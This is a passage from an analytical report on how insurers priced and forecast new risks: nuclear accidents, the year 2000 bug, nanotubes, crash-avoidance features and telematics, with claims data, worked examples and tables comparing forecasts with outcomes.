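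The rest of the world adds two catastrophes, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, or about one per 10,000. In 2019 a site with one reactor paid an average of $987,000 for $450 million of cover, and about $740,000 of that went into the reserve. That is enough to pay for a total loss about every 600 years, some 16 times as often as the world record suggests. With so few events, a true rate three or four times higher would not be surprising, but it would still leave a wide margin. The reserve also had to cover ordinary lawsuits, and insurers could argue that one early catastrophe would have emptied it. Still, the gross price of this first layer looks high, and insurers acknowledged this by giving refunds.

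Insurers collect no premium for most of the potential cost of a nuclear accident, because it is above the limit of their cover. Arceneaux and colleagues put the damage from Fukushima at more than $200 billion, counting replacement electricity and lost reputation as well as clean-up and support for evacuees. The plant's owner, TEPCO, needed state help, including government bonds worth 5 trillion yen (about $60 billion). The Soviet state had no private insurer to share the cost of Chernobyl, and Belarus alone later estimated its losses at $235 billion over thirty years. If there is one such accident every 10,000 reactor-years, a $200 billion loss averages $20 million per reactor per year, twenty times the average American premium. This estimate is crude because American reactors and safety rules differ from Soviet and Japanese ones.

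If the damage from an American reactor accident exceeded the first layer of cover, other reactor owners would have to contribute. The law has required this since the 1970s. In 2020 this second layer stood at $12.9 billion, with contributions capped at $137.6 million per reactor. Congress would have to vote on any further payments.

WASH-740 estimated the scale of a catastrophe well. Its damage figure of $7 billion, about $64 billion in 2019 money, is within a factor of four of the cost of either real catastrophe. Its upper figure of 3,400 deaths is close to the 4,000 that UN agencies estimated in 2005 might eventually result from Chernobyl's radiation among the people most exposed, although the two figures do not count the same groups. It also described such accidents as extremely unlikely but gave no probability, so the accuracy of that forecast cannot be measured.

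Insurers have gained confidence slowly. Their 1957 limit of $60 million equals $546 million in 2019 dollars, more than the $450 million they offered in 2019. The limit has since risen to $500 million, according to American Nuclear Insurers. But the pool's members kept 66% of the risk themselves in 2019, up from 31% in 1998, with reinsurers and a utility-owned insurer taking the rest. After Fukushima one member left, but premiums and reserves did not change, which suggests that the price mostly pays for capital rather than tracking the estimated chance of a meltdown.

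### The year 2000 bug

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they might treat 2000 as 1900. Unlike with a reactor accident, insurers knew in advance when this failure might occur. It could affect every customer on the same day, so an insurer could not spread the losses across good and bad years. Because most policies run for a year, insurers that changed their wording by the end of 1998 could have exclusions in place across their business by 1 January 2000.

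London underwriters published an exclusion for date-recognition failures in December 1997. In the United States, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording, produced optional exclusions for general liability policies in 1997 and 1998. These exclusions removed cover for claims arising from a computer's failure to handle dates from 2000 onwards, and for claims against anyone who had given advice or done repairs to prevent such a failure. Meanwhile, underwriters sent customers questionnaires about their preparations.

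Gartner, a technology research firm, estimated that repairing the year 2000 bug would cost $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide. An analyst at Giga Information Group, another research firm, told Congress in 1997 that litigation could cost $1 trillion or more. Both firms sold advice to companies worried about the bug.

There were lawsuits, but on a much smaller scale. In one of the first, a Michigan grocer sued over cash registers that could not accept credit cards expiring in 2000, and settled for $250,000. In July 1999 Congress passed a law that generally gave defendants up to 90 days to respond and fix a fault before a customer could sue. When the date came, a scattering of systems failed. The United States lost data from some spy satellites for a few days, and a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women.

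The largest insurance dispute was about the cost of prevention. The telephone company GTE, the Port of Seattle and others asked their property insurers to reimburse what they had spent on repairing software. They relied on an old marine insurance clause that covers a policyholder's spending to save property from an insured loss, such as paying for a tow to keep a ship off the rocks. GTE's claim alone was for hundreds of millions of dollars. A Washington state court ruled against the port in 2002, and a federal appeals court ruled against GTE in 2004, partly because its policies already excluded defects in design. The general exclusions in old policies barred much of what the new wording was meant to exclude.

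People still disagree about why so little went wrong. A US Senate committee concluded in early 2000 that the repairs had averted a crisis, and many of the engineers who found and fixed faults agree. The US Commerce Department had estimated that American government and business would spend about $100 billion on the problem. The economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that much of this money was wasted, because countries and small organisations that prepared late or hardly at all also had few serious failures. His comparison is the best available evidence that the threat was exaggerated, but late starters often depended less on computers, and they benefited from corrected software that suppliers had produced for everyone else. They could also wait to see what broke. The repairs probably prevented serious trouble in large old systems such as those of banks, while much of the other spending probably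 achieved very little.

The claims insurers received cannot settle the argument. The repairs, the new law and the exclusions all reduced claims, and no group of insurers kept full cover for unrepaired systems, so there is no comparison. Excluding the risk also cost insurers little, because an insurer loses few customers when its rivals adopt the same standard exclusion.

### Nanotechnology and electromagnetic fields

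Reinsurers have issued similar warnings about risks that, unlike the year 2000 bug, had no known date. In 1996 Swiss Re, one of the largest reinsurers, published a report that called the health risk from electromagnetic fields, such as those around power lines, a "phantom risk". It was concerned that courts might award damages even if science never showed any harm. Some insurers excluded claims related to these fields from liability cover. The World Health Organization's cancer agency has classed both power-line magnetic fields and the radio waves from mobile phones as possibly carcinogenic, its weakest positive category, but a large 2024 review commissioned by the organization found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer. There has been no wave of successful injury claims.

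Swiss Re raised the risks of nanotechnology, the use of materials engineered at the scale of billionths of a metre, in 2004. In 2008 researchers reported that long carbon nanotubes caused asbestos-like damage in mice, and the American insurer Continental Western introduced an exclusion for nanotubes, citing the comparison with asbestos. As with power lines, no wave of claims comparable to that for asbestos has appeared. The lack of claims is weaker evidence of safety for nanotubes than for power lines, which people have lived beside for a century, because most workers first handled nanotubes within the past 25 years. That is too recent to rule out a disease that develops as slowly as those asbestos causes.

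### What an early exclusion reveals

If an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of losing $100,000 next year, it should expect about 100 claims costing $10 million in total. If the losses are independent, it will seldom pay more than $13 million. If instead there is a 1% chance that a single fault hits all 10,000 customers together, the expected cost is still $10 million, but the insurer will pay either nothing or $1 billion. It may therefore cover the first risk and exclude the second.

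*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual conditions for insuring a risk, including separate conditions that the insurer can assess the probability, that losses are independent and that the largest possible loss is limited. Nuclear accidents did not meet the last condition until the insurance pools and Congress set a limit. Companies then sold cover for the same hazard that their ordinary policies excluded, so they cannot have thought accidents were likely. The year 2000 bug did not meet the condition that losses be independent. The asbestos exclusions of the 1980s were different, because insurers by then expected more claims.

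An insurer's actions can suggest whether it excludes a risk because it fears the size of a loss or because it expects frequent losses. An insurer that fears the size of a loss will often sell the same cover elsewhere under a strict limit, and will exclude careful and careless customers alike. One that expects frequent losses has reason to quote a high price or ask for safer practices first. These signs are also useful for judging the exclusions that insurers have recently written for AI. How long an exclusion has lasted is much weaker evidence, since home and car policies in the United States still exclude nuclear accidents after nearly seventy years in which no such accident has used up the pool's cover.

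## Crash-avoidance features: predicted and measured effects on claims

Nuclear accidents and the year 2000 bug produced too few insured losses to test forecasts closely. Car crashes produce millions of claims a year, and when a carmaker adds a safety system to a model, researchers can compare that model's claims with and without it. American car insurers fund the Highway Loss Data Institute, which makes these comparisons, and its sister body, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). The Highway Loss Data Institute also forecasts how long each feature will take to spread through the cars on American roads, so the timing of its forecasts can be checked.

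### Anti-lock brakes

Hard braking can lock a car's wheels, making it skid and lose steering. Anti-lock brakes prevent this by releasing and reapplying the pressure many times a second. Kahane and Dang (2009), in *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs*, a study for the American road safety agency NHTSA, report that expert drivers made 494 straight emergency stops on test tracks with four-wheel systems and the vehicle never swung off line. On wet roads the systems typically shortened the stopping distance by 14%. A German analysis of past crashes predicted that severe crashes would fall by 10% to 15% if every car had them.

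Some states wrote this expectation into law. New York's *Motor Vehicle Liability, Comprehensive And Collision Insurance Rates* (New York Code, 2006) requires an "appropriate reduction" in premiums for cars with factory-installed anti-lock brakes, and Florida and New Jersey also required discounts. USAA, then the fifth-largest American car insurer, also gave 5% to 10% off in other states. State Farm, the largest, gave a discount only where the law required one.

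The Highway Loss Data Institute published the first claims study of four-wheel anti-lock brakes on cars in January 1994. It compared claims per 1,000 insured cars for models that gained the brakes as standard equipment in 1992 with those for the 1991 versions, which lacked them. The brakes had little or no effect on how often owners claimed or on the average payment. Carmakers told the Los Angeles Times (*Anti-Lock Brakes Slammed by Insurance Study*) that the sample was too small. The data also included many low-speed bumps that no braking system would have prevented, so the study could have missed a benefit in serious crashes.

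Later that year, NHTSA found that the average concealed opposite effects on different types of crash, which roughly cancelled out. *Preliminary Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Antilock Brake Systems for Passenger Cars* (Kahane 1994) compared crashes that the brakes might affect with crashes they should barely affect, such as collisions between vehicles on dry roads. Cars from the last two model years without the brakes had 246 fatal collisions with other vehicles on wet roads and 1,021 on dry roads, a ratio of 0.241. Cars from the first two years with the brakes had 158 and 858, a ratio of 0.184, which is 24% lower. But fatal crashes in which a car ran off the road rose from 431 to 463, and their ratio to dry-road collisions rose by 28%.

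Nobody has convincingly explained the extra run-off-road crashes. Some drivers may have released the brake pedal when they felt it vibrate, or swerved off the road in a car that would have skidded straight ahead without anti-lock brakes. Others may have driven faster because they trusted the brakes. In Munich, taxi drivers randomly assigned cars with or without anti-lock brakes had the same overall crash rate but different kinds of crashes.

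Insurers responded to the claims data by reconsidering their discounts for anti-lock brakes. The Washington Post's *Insurers Doubt Value of Anti-Lock Brakes* (1995) reported that USAA had told 2.5 million customers it was ending its discount except in the three states that required one, and that Allstate was considering doing the same. A General Motors spokesman complained that insurers had urged carmakers to install the brakes.

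However, the early data did not predict the next decade's results well. Kahane and Dang studied crashes from 1995 to 2007, after safety campaigns had taught drivers to keep their foot on the brake pedal, and found that anti-lock brakes reduced crashes of all kinds by 6% in cars and 8% in light trucks and vans. The effect on fatal crashes was still close to zero. USAA's original discount of 5% to 10% was therefore closer to the long-run reduction in crashes than the zero discount that replaced it, although police-reported crashes and insurance claims are not quite the same measure.

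Laws requiring insurance discounts for anti-lock brakes have outlasted the argument for them. Florida's *Insurance discounts for specified motor vehicle equipment* (Florida Statutes, 2024) still requires one, and State Farm's *Competitive Florida auto insurance discounts and potential savings* still lists it. Nearly every recent car has anti-lock brakes, so the discount now has little effect on what customers pay. For example, an insurer that needs $1,000 from each customer can set the price at $1,053 and take 5% off.

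### Stability control

Electronic stability control builds on anti-lock brakes by braking individual wheels to bring a car back into line when it begins to slide. NHTSA evaluated it in 2007 using crashes up to 2004, and Kahane and Dang summarise the results. Among cars that already had anti-lock brakes, stability control cut fatal run-off-road crashes by 36%, all fatal crashes by 14% and all crashes by 8%. Among light trucks and vans, the reductions were 70%, 28% and 10%.

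Anti-lock brakes and stability control reduced crashes by similar amounts for cars, 6% and 8%, so an insurer that looked only at the number of crashes would have rated them about equally. But their effects on deaths were very different, and deaths and serious injuries produce the largest liability claims. The government required stability control on new light vehicles from September 2011. It never required anti-lock brakes by themselves, but all stability control systems include them.

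### Automatic emergency braking

Front crash prevention systems use radar, cameras or lasers to detect a vehicle ahead. Some only warn the driver, and others also brake. They mainly prevent rear-end collisions, so their effect should appear first in property damage liability claims, which cover damage the insured driver does to other people's vehicles.

By 2015, studies were reporting property damage claim frequencies 7% to 15% lower for cars with these systems. The lower end of that range is consistent with systems that only warn the driver. IIHS (2012) reported reductions of 10% to 14% for optional braking systems on some Acura, Mercedes-Benz and Volvo models. It said these were 1.4 to 2 times its estimates for earlier warning systems, which implies a reduction of about 7% for warnings alone.

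Earlier results varied much more. The Highway Loss Data Institute's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2012) lists an 8% reduction for a Mercedes-Benz system in 2009 and a 27% reduction for Volvo's City Safety in 2011. The Volvo study compared the car with other midsize luxury SUVs, whose owners may drive differently. Comparing cars of the same model with and without the feature avoids that problem, but if the feature is optional, the people who pay extra for it may be more careful drivers.

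Injury claims are rarer, so the estimates for them are less precise. In its 2015 update of the same bulletin, the institute reported reductions in injury liability claims of 4% to 39% for warning systems and 14% to 35% for systems that brake. The best-selling Honda Accord had a statistically significant reduction of 27%.

Because carmakers now sell features together, the institute's newest study, *2015–23 Mazda advanced driver assistance systems* (Highway Loss Data Institute, 2025), assigns each car to one of six bundles and estimates an effect for each bundle. Every bundle included automatic front braking. The most basic bundle reduced property damage claims by 13% and injury liability claims by 9%, according to IIHS figures in The Truth About Cars' *Auto Insurance Institute Claims More Tech Means More Safety*. Claims Journal (2026) reported larger benefits from bigger and more recent bundles.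 Mazda was improving its older features while it added new ones, so the study cannot separate the benefit of more features from the benefit of better ones.

The 13% is within the range from 2015, so the insurers' early estimates for automatic braking have held up much better than their early estimate for anti-lock brakes, perhaps because automatic braking does not rely on the driver to use it correctly. The estimates were also far below the technology's theoretical potential. IIHS estimated in 2008 that crash-avoidance systems were relevant to 3.4 million crashes a year. In 2011, after allowing for the systems' limits, it estimated that four of them could prevent or soften 1.9 million.

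### How fast the features spread

In 2012 the Highway Loss Data Institute published its first forecast of how features spread, and it has updated the forecast repeatedly. It matches lists of each model's equipment to registration records, then estimates how many new vehicles will come onto the road and how many old ones will leave it. For example, 13.57 million vehicles from the 2008 model year were on American roads in 2010. Earlier model years had shrunk by 1.46% in a year at that age, so the institute expected 13.37 million in 2011. It then fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of vehicles with each feature and extended the curve to 2050.

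The table gives the year the institute expected each feature to reach 95% of registered vehicles, and the share that had it in 2023 according to the 2024 update. The 2012 and 2015 forecasts count every vehicle whose model offered the feature, even as an option. The 2024 forecasts count only vehicles the institute estimates actually have it, except for stability control, where it lacked the data.

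| Feature | 2012 forecast | 2015 forecast | 2024 forecast | Offered on model, 2023 | Actually on vehicle, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability control | 2029 | 2032 | 2034 | 80% | no estimate |
| Front crash prevention | 2049 | 2045 | 2044 | 44% | 32% |
| Rear cameras | none | 2036 | 2040 | 66% | 57% |
| Rear parking sensors | none | 2037 | 2043 | 58% | 47% |
| Blind spot monitoring | none | 2039 | 2045 | 44% | 30% |
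| Lane departure warning | none | 2042 | 2045 | 41% | 28% |
| Adaptive headlights | none | 2045 | after 2050 | 13% | 7% |

Stability control offers the fairest comparison, because the institute has always counted it the same way. The expected date has slipped by five years, even though the government had already set the schedule for putting the feature in new cars. Part of the delay comes from the institute's later decision to count vehicles up to 40 model years old instead of 37, but most of it probably comes from owners keeping their cars longer. The 2012 forecast assumed that old cars would disappear at the same rate as in the past. S&P Global Mobility's *U.S. Vehicle Age Rises Again to 12.8 Years in 2025* (2025) counted 289 million light vehicles, of which owners scrap about 4.5% a year. At that rate, it takes about 22 years to scrap as many vehicles as are now on the road.

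The institute made the opposite error with front crash prevention, underestimating how quickly it would spread. Only 12% of new models offered a collision warning in the 2010 model year, and the institute calculated that if growth stayed on the same path, the feature would not reach 95% of vehicles until about 2049. Twenty carmakers later promised to put automatic braking on nearly all new vehicles by September 2022, and by the 2023 model year front crash prevention was standard on 79% of models. The expected date is now only five years earlier, because so many older cars remain in use. The institute had anticipated this delay, calculating in 2012 that even if every new car had a warning system from the 2013 model year, 95% of vehicles would not have one until 2034.

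The 2015 update shows that an early trend can be a poor guide to what carmakers will do. In 2014 front crash prevention and adaptive headlights, which turn with the steering, were each available on 5% of vehicles, and the institute forecast that both would reach 95% in 2045. By 2023 front crash prevention had reached 44% and adaptive headlights 13%. Carmakers had found other ways to make good headlights, and for several years fewer models had adaptive ones as standard.

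None of the 95% dates in the table has arrived, so these scores are provisional. The best completed test is a shorter forecast that started from 2018. Automotive Fleet reported that the institute expected automatic front braking to go from about 5% of vehicles to 24% in 2023, and more than half of vehicles to have rear cameras. The 2024 update put the actual shares at 28% and 57%. The institute underestimated five years of growth in automatic braking by about a sixth, even though new registrations fell by 22% in the pandemic year of 2020. Both the 5% and the 28% are estimates, because the institute has data on the options buyers chose for only 13 carmakers.

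The institute has a good forecasting record. It was right about the direction of change for every feature, close on the size of the change over five years, and within about five years on the dates that can be compared for stability control and front crash prevention. Its task was easier than most technology forecasting because it was predicting the spread of products already on sale, and most of the cars that would be on the road in five years already existed. Its forecasts were least reliable when the outcome depended on carmakers' decisions.

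The slow spread of crash-avoidance features also limits how much change any one insurer has to forecast. If automatic braking cuts property damage claims by 13%, it reduced all such claims by about 0.5% in 2015, when models offering it made up 4% of vehicles, and by about 3.6% in 2023. The institute expects 51% of vehicles to have it in 2028, which would make the reduction 6.6%. The National Safety Council, summarising the institute's 2025 update, gives 55% for 2029. On these figures, the feature reduces property damage claims across the whole market by roughly half a percentage point more each year, a change small enough for insurers to account for in their annual price changes.

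### Swiss Re's $20 billion

The reinsurer Swiss Re also used the institute's adoption figures. *The future of motor insurance* (HERE and Swiss Re, 2016), written with the digital mapping company HERE, projected car insurance premiums in the 14 largest markets, including the United States, China and Egypt. Premiums were $510 billion in 2015. Excluding inflation, they would reach $616 billion in 2020 if vehicle technology stayed at its 2015 level, or $594 billion allowing for new technology, a difference of $22 billion, or 3.6%. Neither company sold policies based on the projection, and HERE sells location data to the insurers and carmakers the report was addressing.

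Swiss Re started with British police data on the causes of accidents. For each cause, it estimated how many accidents driver assistance would prevent if every car had it and every driver used it. A basic package of warnings would prevent 11.6% of accidents on ordinary roads and 16.3% on motorways. A more sophisticated package, with emergency braking and lane keeping, would prevent 27.5% on ordinary roads and 25.7% on motorways. Swiss Re then scaled these figures down using the institute's 2014 adoption rates and estimated that there would be 4.3% fewer accidents in 2020, or about 6% fewer with the effects of internet-connected cars.

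The caption on the premium chart may be wrong to state that the chart assumes 100% adoption. At full adoption, even the basic package would prevent more than 11% of accidents, which is hard to reconcile with a saving of 3.6%. The saving is much closer to the 4.3%.

Only the $594 billion forecast can be compared with actual premiums, because the $616 billion is an estimate of what premiums would have been without driver assistance. If premiums in 2020 had been exactly $594 billion, driver assistance might have saved $22 billion, or it might have saved nothing while car sales grew more slowly than Swiss Re expected. The $616 billion implies growth of 3.8% a year and the $594 billion implies 3.1%, so an error of about 0.7 percentage points in the forecast of ordinary growth would be as large as the entire predicted effect of the technology. Changes in exchange rates across the 14 countries could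 easily cause an error of that size, and the pandemic disrupted driving and car sales in 2020.

The steps behind the total are easier to test. Dividing the 3.6% of accidents that the sophisticated package was projected to prevent by its full effect of 27.5% gives an assumed adoption rate of about 13%. If automatic braking spread evenly through American cars between 2018 and 2023, about 14% had it in 2020, so the assumed rate was probably about right for the United States but probably too high for markets such as India and Indonesia. The assumed effect looks too large. Cars with automatic braking have had about 13% fewer property damage claims, which is about half the assumed 27.5%. One reason is that police data leave out most parking accidents, and Swiss Re cited an Allianz estimate that 40% of accidents causing damage happen while parking or manoeuvring. For American cars in 2020, 14% adoption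 and a 13% effect would reduce property damage claims by about 2%, compared with the projected 4.3% reduction in accidents.

### Why fewer crashes can save little money

Swiss Re and HERE also expected driver assistance to make repairs cheaper, because a car that brakes before an impact hits at a lower speed. They did not allow for the price of the equipment. Cameras and radar units are often mounted behind the windscreen, bumpers and grille, where a minor collision can break them, and a repairer may have to recalibrate them even if they are undamaged.

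If the frequency of claims falls by 13%, a 14.9% rise in the average claim cancels the saving, because 0.87 × 1.149 ≈ 1. If frequency falls by only 5%, as it did for damage to the insured car in the 2009 Mercedes-Benz study, a 5.3% rise is enough.

The table applies those two reductions to hypothetical claims from 1,000 cars. Sensors add $1,000 to 40% of repairs to the insured cars, which raises the average repair cost from $5,000 to $5,400.

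| Type of claim | Without the features | With the features |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to the insured cars | 60 × $5,000 = $300,000 | 57 × $5,400 = $307,800 |
| Damage to other people's cars | 30 × $4,000 = $120,000 | 26.1 × $4,000 = $104,400 |
| Total | $420,000 | $412,200 |

Both kinds of claim become less frequent, but the insurer saves only 1.9% overall and pays more than before for damage to its own customers' cars. The other cars in these collisions increasingly have sensors too. If that raises the average payment for them by 8%, to $4,320, the insurer's total rises to $420,552, which eliminates the saving. Insurers of older cars without driver assistance also have to pay for damaged sensors in the cars their customers hit.

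However, the average claim can rise even when repairs do not cost more. Suppose an insurer usually has 50 claims of $2,000 and 50 of $8,000, an average of $5,000. If automatic braking prevents 20 of the small ones, the average rises by 15%, to $5,750, but the insurer's total cost falls by 8%. Other changes in cars also affect the average. In a 2024 talk reported by Autobody News in *Vehicle Characteristics, ADAS Features Shifting Claims Frequency, Severity*, Kay Wakeman, an analyst at the Highway Loss Data Institute and IIHS, said that vehicles were becoming larger, heavier and faster, which makes accidents more severe, while automatic braking was reducing the number of accidents.

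## Telematics: forecasts of adoption and of accuracy

Telematics insurance uses a plug-in device, a fixed "black box" or a phone app to record how, when and how far a person drives, and the insurer adjusts the premium accordingly. From about 2011, consultants and market researchers forecast that many drivers would soon accept this monitoring. Insurers and their advisers also expected driving data to predict claims better than age, driving record or credit score. That expectation has held up fairly well, though the companies selling driving scores overstated the scores' accuracy. Forecasts of worldwide adoption were several times too high, but forecasts for single countries were more accurate.

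The idea behind telematics is much older than the equipment. In 1929 the actuary Paul Dorweiler named speed, mileage and driver habits as causes of claims, and regretted that no device could record them. Karapiperis, Birnbaum and colleagues recount this in *Usage-Based Insurance and Vehicle Telematics* (2015), a study for the NAIC, the association of American state insurance regulators.

### From driving data to a price

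An insurer can learn very little from one driver's claims, because a driver with a claim frequency of 5% a year has on average one claim every 20 years. The same driver may brake hard every week. Insurers therefore look for recorded habits that are correlated with claims across large groups of drivers, and score each driver on those habits.

Progressive, the American insurer that pioneered telematics, began by recording mileage, time of day, speed and hard braking. Phone apps can also detect handheld calls and screen use, which insurers listed among their data for the Maryland Insurance Administration's *Telematics Survey Report* (2025). Mileage measures exposure. Late-night driving is associated with darkness, tiredness and alcohol, hard braking can be a sign of following too closely, and phone use distracts the driver.

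Suppose an insurer's data support these factors for one driver, where 1.00 is the average:

- 0.80 for driving only 6,000 miles a year
- 1.05 for some trips after midnight
- 1.10 for frequent hard braking
- 1.15 for handling a phone while moving

Multiplying the factors gives 1.06. If the loss cost for similar drivers is $800, this driver's is about $850, despite the low mileage. Without the phone use, it would be about $740.

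In 2015 Progressive and Nationwide promised that driving data would never raise a premium, so a driver with a poor score would have received no discount. That has changed. Among enrolled Maryland policies in 2023, the telematics score lowered the price at renewal for 31%, raised it for 24% and made no difference to the rest, some of which had not yet come up for renewal. Most insurers there also average the scores of everyone on a policy and give a neutral score to anyone who declines, so a driver who would earn 20% off alone gets 10% if the other driver on the policy declines.

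Simple scores count events, such as hard stops. More detailed ones use second-by-second records with maps and weather, because a sudden stop on a motorway means something different from one on a quiet lane. Both kinds require a lot of claims data. By the credibility standard described earlier, an insurer with a claim frequency of 5% needs about 21,600 insured cars to trust one group's claims fully, or roughly 216,000 if it divides drivers into ten groups by score. Few insurers had that many monitored cars in 2015. The consultancy Towers Watson pooled data from several insurers and sold a score based on it.

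### Forecasts of adoption

The boldest forecasts were global. In 2012, the technology research firm ABI Research expected the number of insurance telematics users worldwide to grow from 1.85 million in 2010 to 89 million in 2017 (ABI Research's *89 Million Insurance Telematics Subscribers Globally by 2017* (2012)). A year later it expected only 5.5 million by the end of 2013, well below the path to 89 million, but it raised its long-term forecast to 107 million, to be reached a year later, in 2018 (ABI Research's *Global Insurance Telematics Subscriptions to Exceed 100 million by 2018* (2013)).

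PTOLEMUS, a consultancy that advises insurers and telematics suppliers, was more careful at first. Its *The rise and rise of telematics in insurance* (2013) forecast that telematics would have 10% of the world market by 2020 and as much as 17% in the United States. Two years later PTOLEMUS counted 12 million customers and expected nearly 100 million vehicles to have telematics insurance by 2020, according to ITS International's *Telematics will ‘uber-ise’ auto insurance industry, says new UBI study* (2015). Its count had grown by about 55% a year since 2013, and reaching 100 million would have taken 53% a year, so the forecast in effect extended the recent trend for five more years. Other forecasters had similar hopes for telematics, including the consultancy Celent, which counted on it in its 2012 scenario of shrinking car insurance premiums.

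PTOLEMUS's latest count, in *Faster than Uber* (2025), is 60 million customers, after growth of almost 17% a year over the previous two years. That implies about 44 million in 2023. If growth was steady between 2015 and 2023, there were about 28 million in 2020, less than a third of the forecast.

Karapiperis and colleagues quote two American forecasts, one too low and the other about right. In 2011 the research firm Frost & Sullivan expected 1.1 million users by 2017, but PTOLEMUS counted 2.5 million in the United States by October 2013. The research firm SMA forecast in 2013 that 36% of car insurers would use telematics by 2020. In Maryland, 53 insurers had a programme in 2021 and 54 had one in 2023, or 43% of the 126 that reported that year.

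The share of drivers enrolled is much lower than the share of insurers offering programmes. Sixteen large Maryland insurers with programmes had enrolled 9.5% of their policies in 2021 and 13.2% in 2023. Customers report somewhat higher participation. The consumer research firm J.D. Power (2022) found 16% of American customers taking part, double the 2016 share, which suggests around 13% in 2020. PTOLEMUS's upper figure of 17% was therefore roughly 30% to 80% too high, a far smaller error than in its worldwide forecast of 2015. Carrier Management's *What if your car insurance reflected how you actually drive* (2026) puts the national total at more than 21 million policyholders in 2024.

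Early surveys of telematics adoption were misleading. One by Towers Watson found that 8.5% of American consumers had a telematics policy in 2014. That would have been far more than the 2.5 million policies PTOLEMUS had counted in 2013, and Maryland's insurers had barely passed that share in 2021.

At the end of 2013, 6% of insured cars in Italy had a black box, and the Italian insurers' association expected 15% to 17% by 2017, according to FIRSTonline. The share exceeded that forecast, reaching 20.5% of contracts in the last quarter of 2017 (FIRSTonline (2018)). The association knew its market, since its members were paying to install the boxes. The share was about 23% in late 2020 and 21.5% a year later, calculated from the insurance regulator's bulletin, IVASS's *Bollettino statistico IPER IV trimestre 2021* (2022). By the end of 2024 it had fallen to 17.8% (IVASS (2025)).

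Italian drivers accepted telematics boxes more often where insurance was expensive. In late 2021, 65.5% of policies in the southern province of Caserta had one, against 4.4% in Bolzano in the far north. Insurers took an average of 43.4% off the list price with a box and 33.3% without, so a policy with a box was about 15% cheaper for the same list price. According to a regulator's report from the mid-2010s, held by the Camera dei deputati, the lower house of parliament, 26 of 40 insurers offered telematics policies, but 14 of the 26 had sold them to fewer than a tenth of their customers.

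The number of telematics policies in Britain grew from 180,000 in 2012 to 296,000 in 2013 (Insurance Post's *Telematics policies increased 61% in 18 months, Biba research shows*) and 975,000 in 2017, when they still covered only about 3% of the country's cars (Insurance Journal's *Telematics-Based Insurance Policies in UK Rise 30% to 975,000 in 2017* (2018)). Most of the demand comes from young drivers, some of whom can save more than £2,000, according to Sobers's *One in six who buy 'black box' car insurance don't know how it works*. In a 2024 survey reported by Life Insurance International, only 2.8% of people aged 25 and over had such a policy. Since one driver in five has bought one at some time, many people evidently leave once ordinary insurance becomes affordable.

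The table sets each forecast against the outcome. Figures marked "est." assume steady growth between PTOLEMUS's counts.

| Forecast | Prediction | Near the target date | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frost & Sullivan, 2011, US | 1.1 million users by 2017 | 2.5 million in 2013 | over 21 million, 2024 |
| ABI Research, 2012, world | 89 million by 2017 | 17 million (est.) | 60 million, 2025 |
| ABI Research, 2013, world | 107 million by 2018 | 20 million (est.) | 60 million, 2025 |
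| PTOLEMUS, 2013, US | up to 17% by 2020 | 9.5% in Maryland, 2021 | 13.2% in Maryland, 2023 |
| SMA, 2013, US | 36% of insurers by 2020 | 53 insurers in Maryland, 2021 | 43% of insurers in Maryland, 2023 |
| Italian insurers, 2014 | 15–17% of cars by 2017 | 20.5% of contracts, late 2017 | 17.8% of contracts, late 2024 |
| PTOLEMUS, 2015, world | nearly 100 million by 2020 | 28 million (est.) | 60 million, 2025 |

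Every forecast was right that telematics use would grow. The worldwide forecasts were about 3.5 to 5.5 times the actual figures, and they came from forecasters who had no insurance policies of their own that depended on them.

### Does driving data predict claims?

In a 2012 analysis of five billion monitored miles, Progressive reported that driving behaviour had more than twice the predictive power of any traditional rating factor, and that the riskiest drivers cost about two and a half times as much in claims as the safest. Robin Harbage, a director at Towers Watson, wrote in the NAIC study that the firm's score was at least three times as predictive as any earlier variable, based on the loss costs of the safest and riskiest tenths of drivers.

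Comparing a driving score with one traditional factor at a time overstates its value. Insurers already combine age, driving record, location and often credit score, and a driving score partly overlaps with these factors. Young people, for example, drive more at night. A fairer test adds driving data to a full traditional model and measures the improvement. Verbelen, Antonio and Claeskens did this in 2018 for young Belgian drivers with black boxes. The driving data improved predictions of claim frequency, and once the model included this data, knowing a driver's sex no longer helped.

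It is harder to measure how much monitoring itself makes drivers safer. Careful drivers have the most to gain from joining, so volunteers would have fewer claims even if monitoring did not change how they drove. Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, separated the two effects at a large American insurer that monitored new customers for a short period. Safer drivers were more likely to volunteer, but those who joined also became 30% safer while they were monitored.

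The distinction affects the price. Suppose drivers who refuse monitoring make 6 claims per 100 cars a year, and those who accept would make 5 without it. If monitoring reduces the volunteers' claims by 30%, to 3.5, they make 42% fewer claims than the others. If the insurer gives them a lasting discount of 42% and then removes the device, their claims may return to 5 per 100, but the premium will cover only 3.5.

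In *Sensor Data and Behavioral Tracking* (2019), Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu found that customers of an American insurer braked hard 21% less often after six months of monitoring, but did not drive significantly fewer miles. Allen Greenberg, a federal highway official, had warned of something like this in a chapter of the NAIC study, arguing that people respond less to a later discount for low mileage than to paying for each mile as they drive it.

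Industry evidence seldom separates the effect of monitoring on driving from the tendency of safer drivers to choose monitoring. Cambridge Mobile Telematics (2025), which sells monitoring technology, reported 22% fewer claims among young drivers in the French programme YouDrive, and a 31% reduction after the insurer opened it to all ages. The company acknowledged that selection accounts for part of these reductions. British brokers credited telematics with a 31% fall in the casualty rate of drivers aged 17 to 19 since 2011, compared with 11% for all drivers. But these figures compare age groups rather than monitored and unmonitored drivers, and most teenagers in those years had no black box.

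A later British figure is weaker evidence still. The telematics firm IMS noted that deaths and serious injuries among 17- to 19-year-olds fell by 37% between 2018 and 2021 (*UK insurers warned privacy concerns are stalling telematics pricing adoption*, Insurance Business). The pandemic stopped driving tests for long stretches of 2020 and 2021, so there were fewer new drivers to have accidents.

### Progressive, GEICO, Root and Metromile

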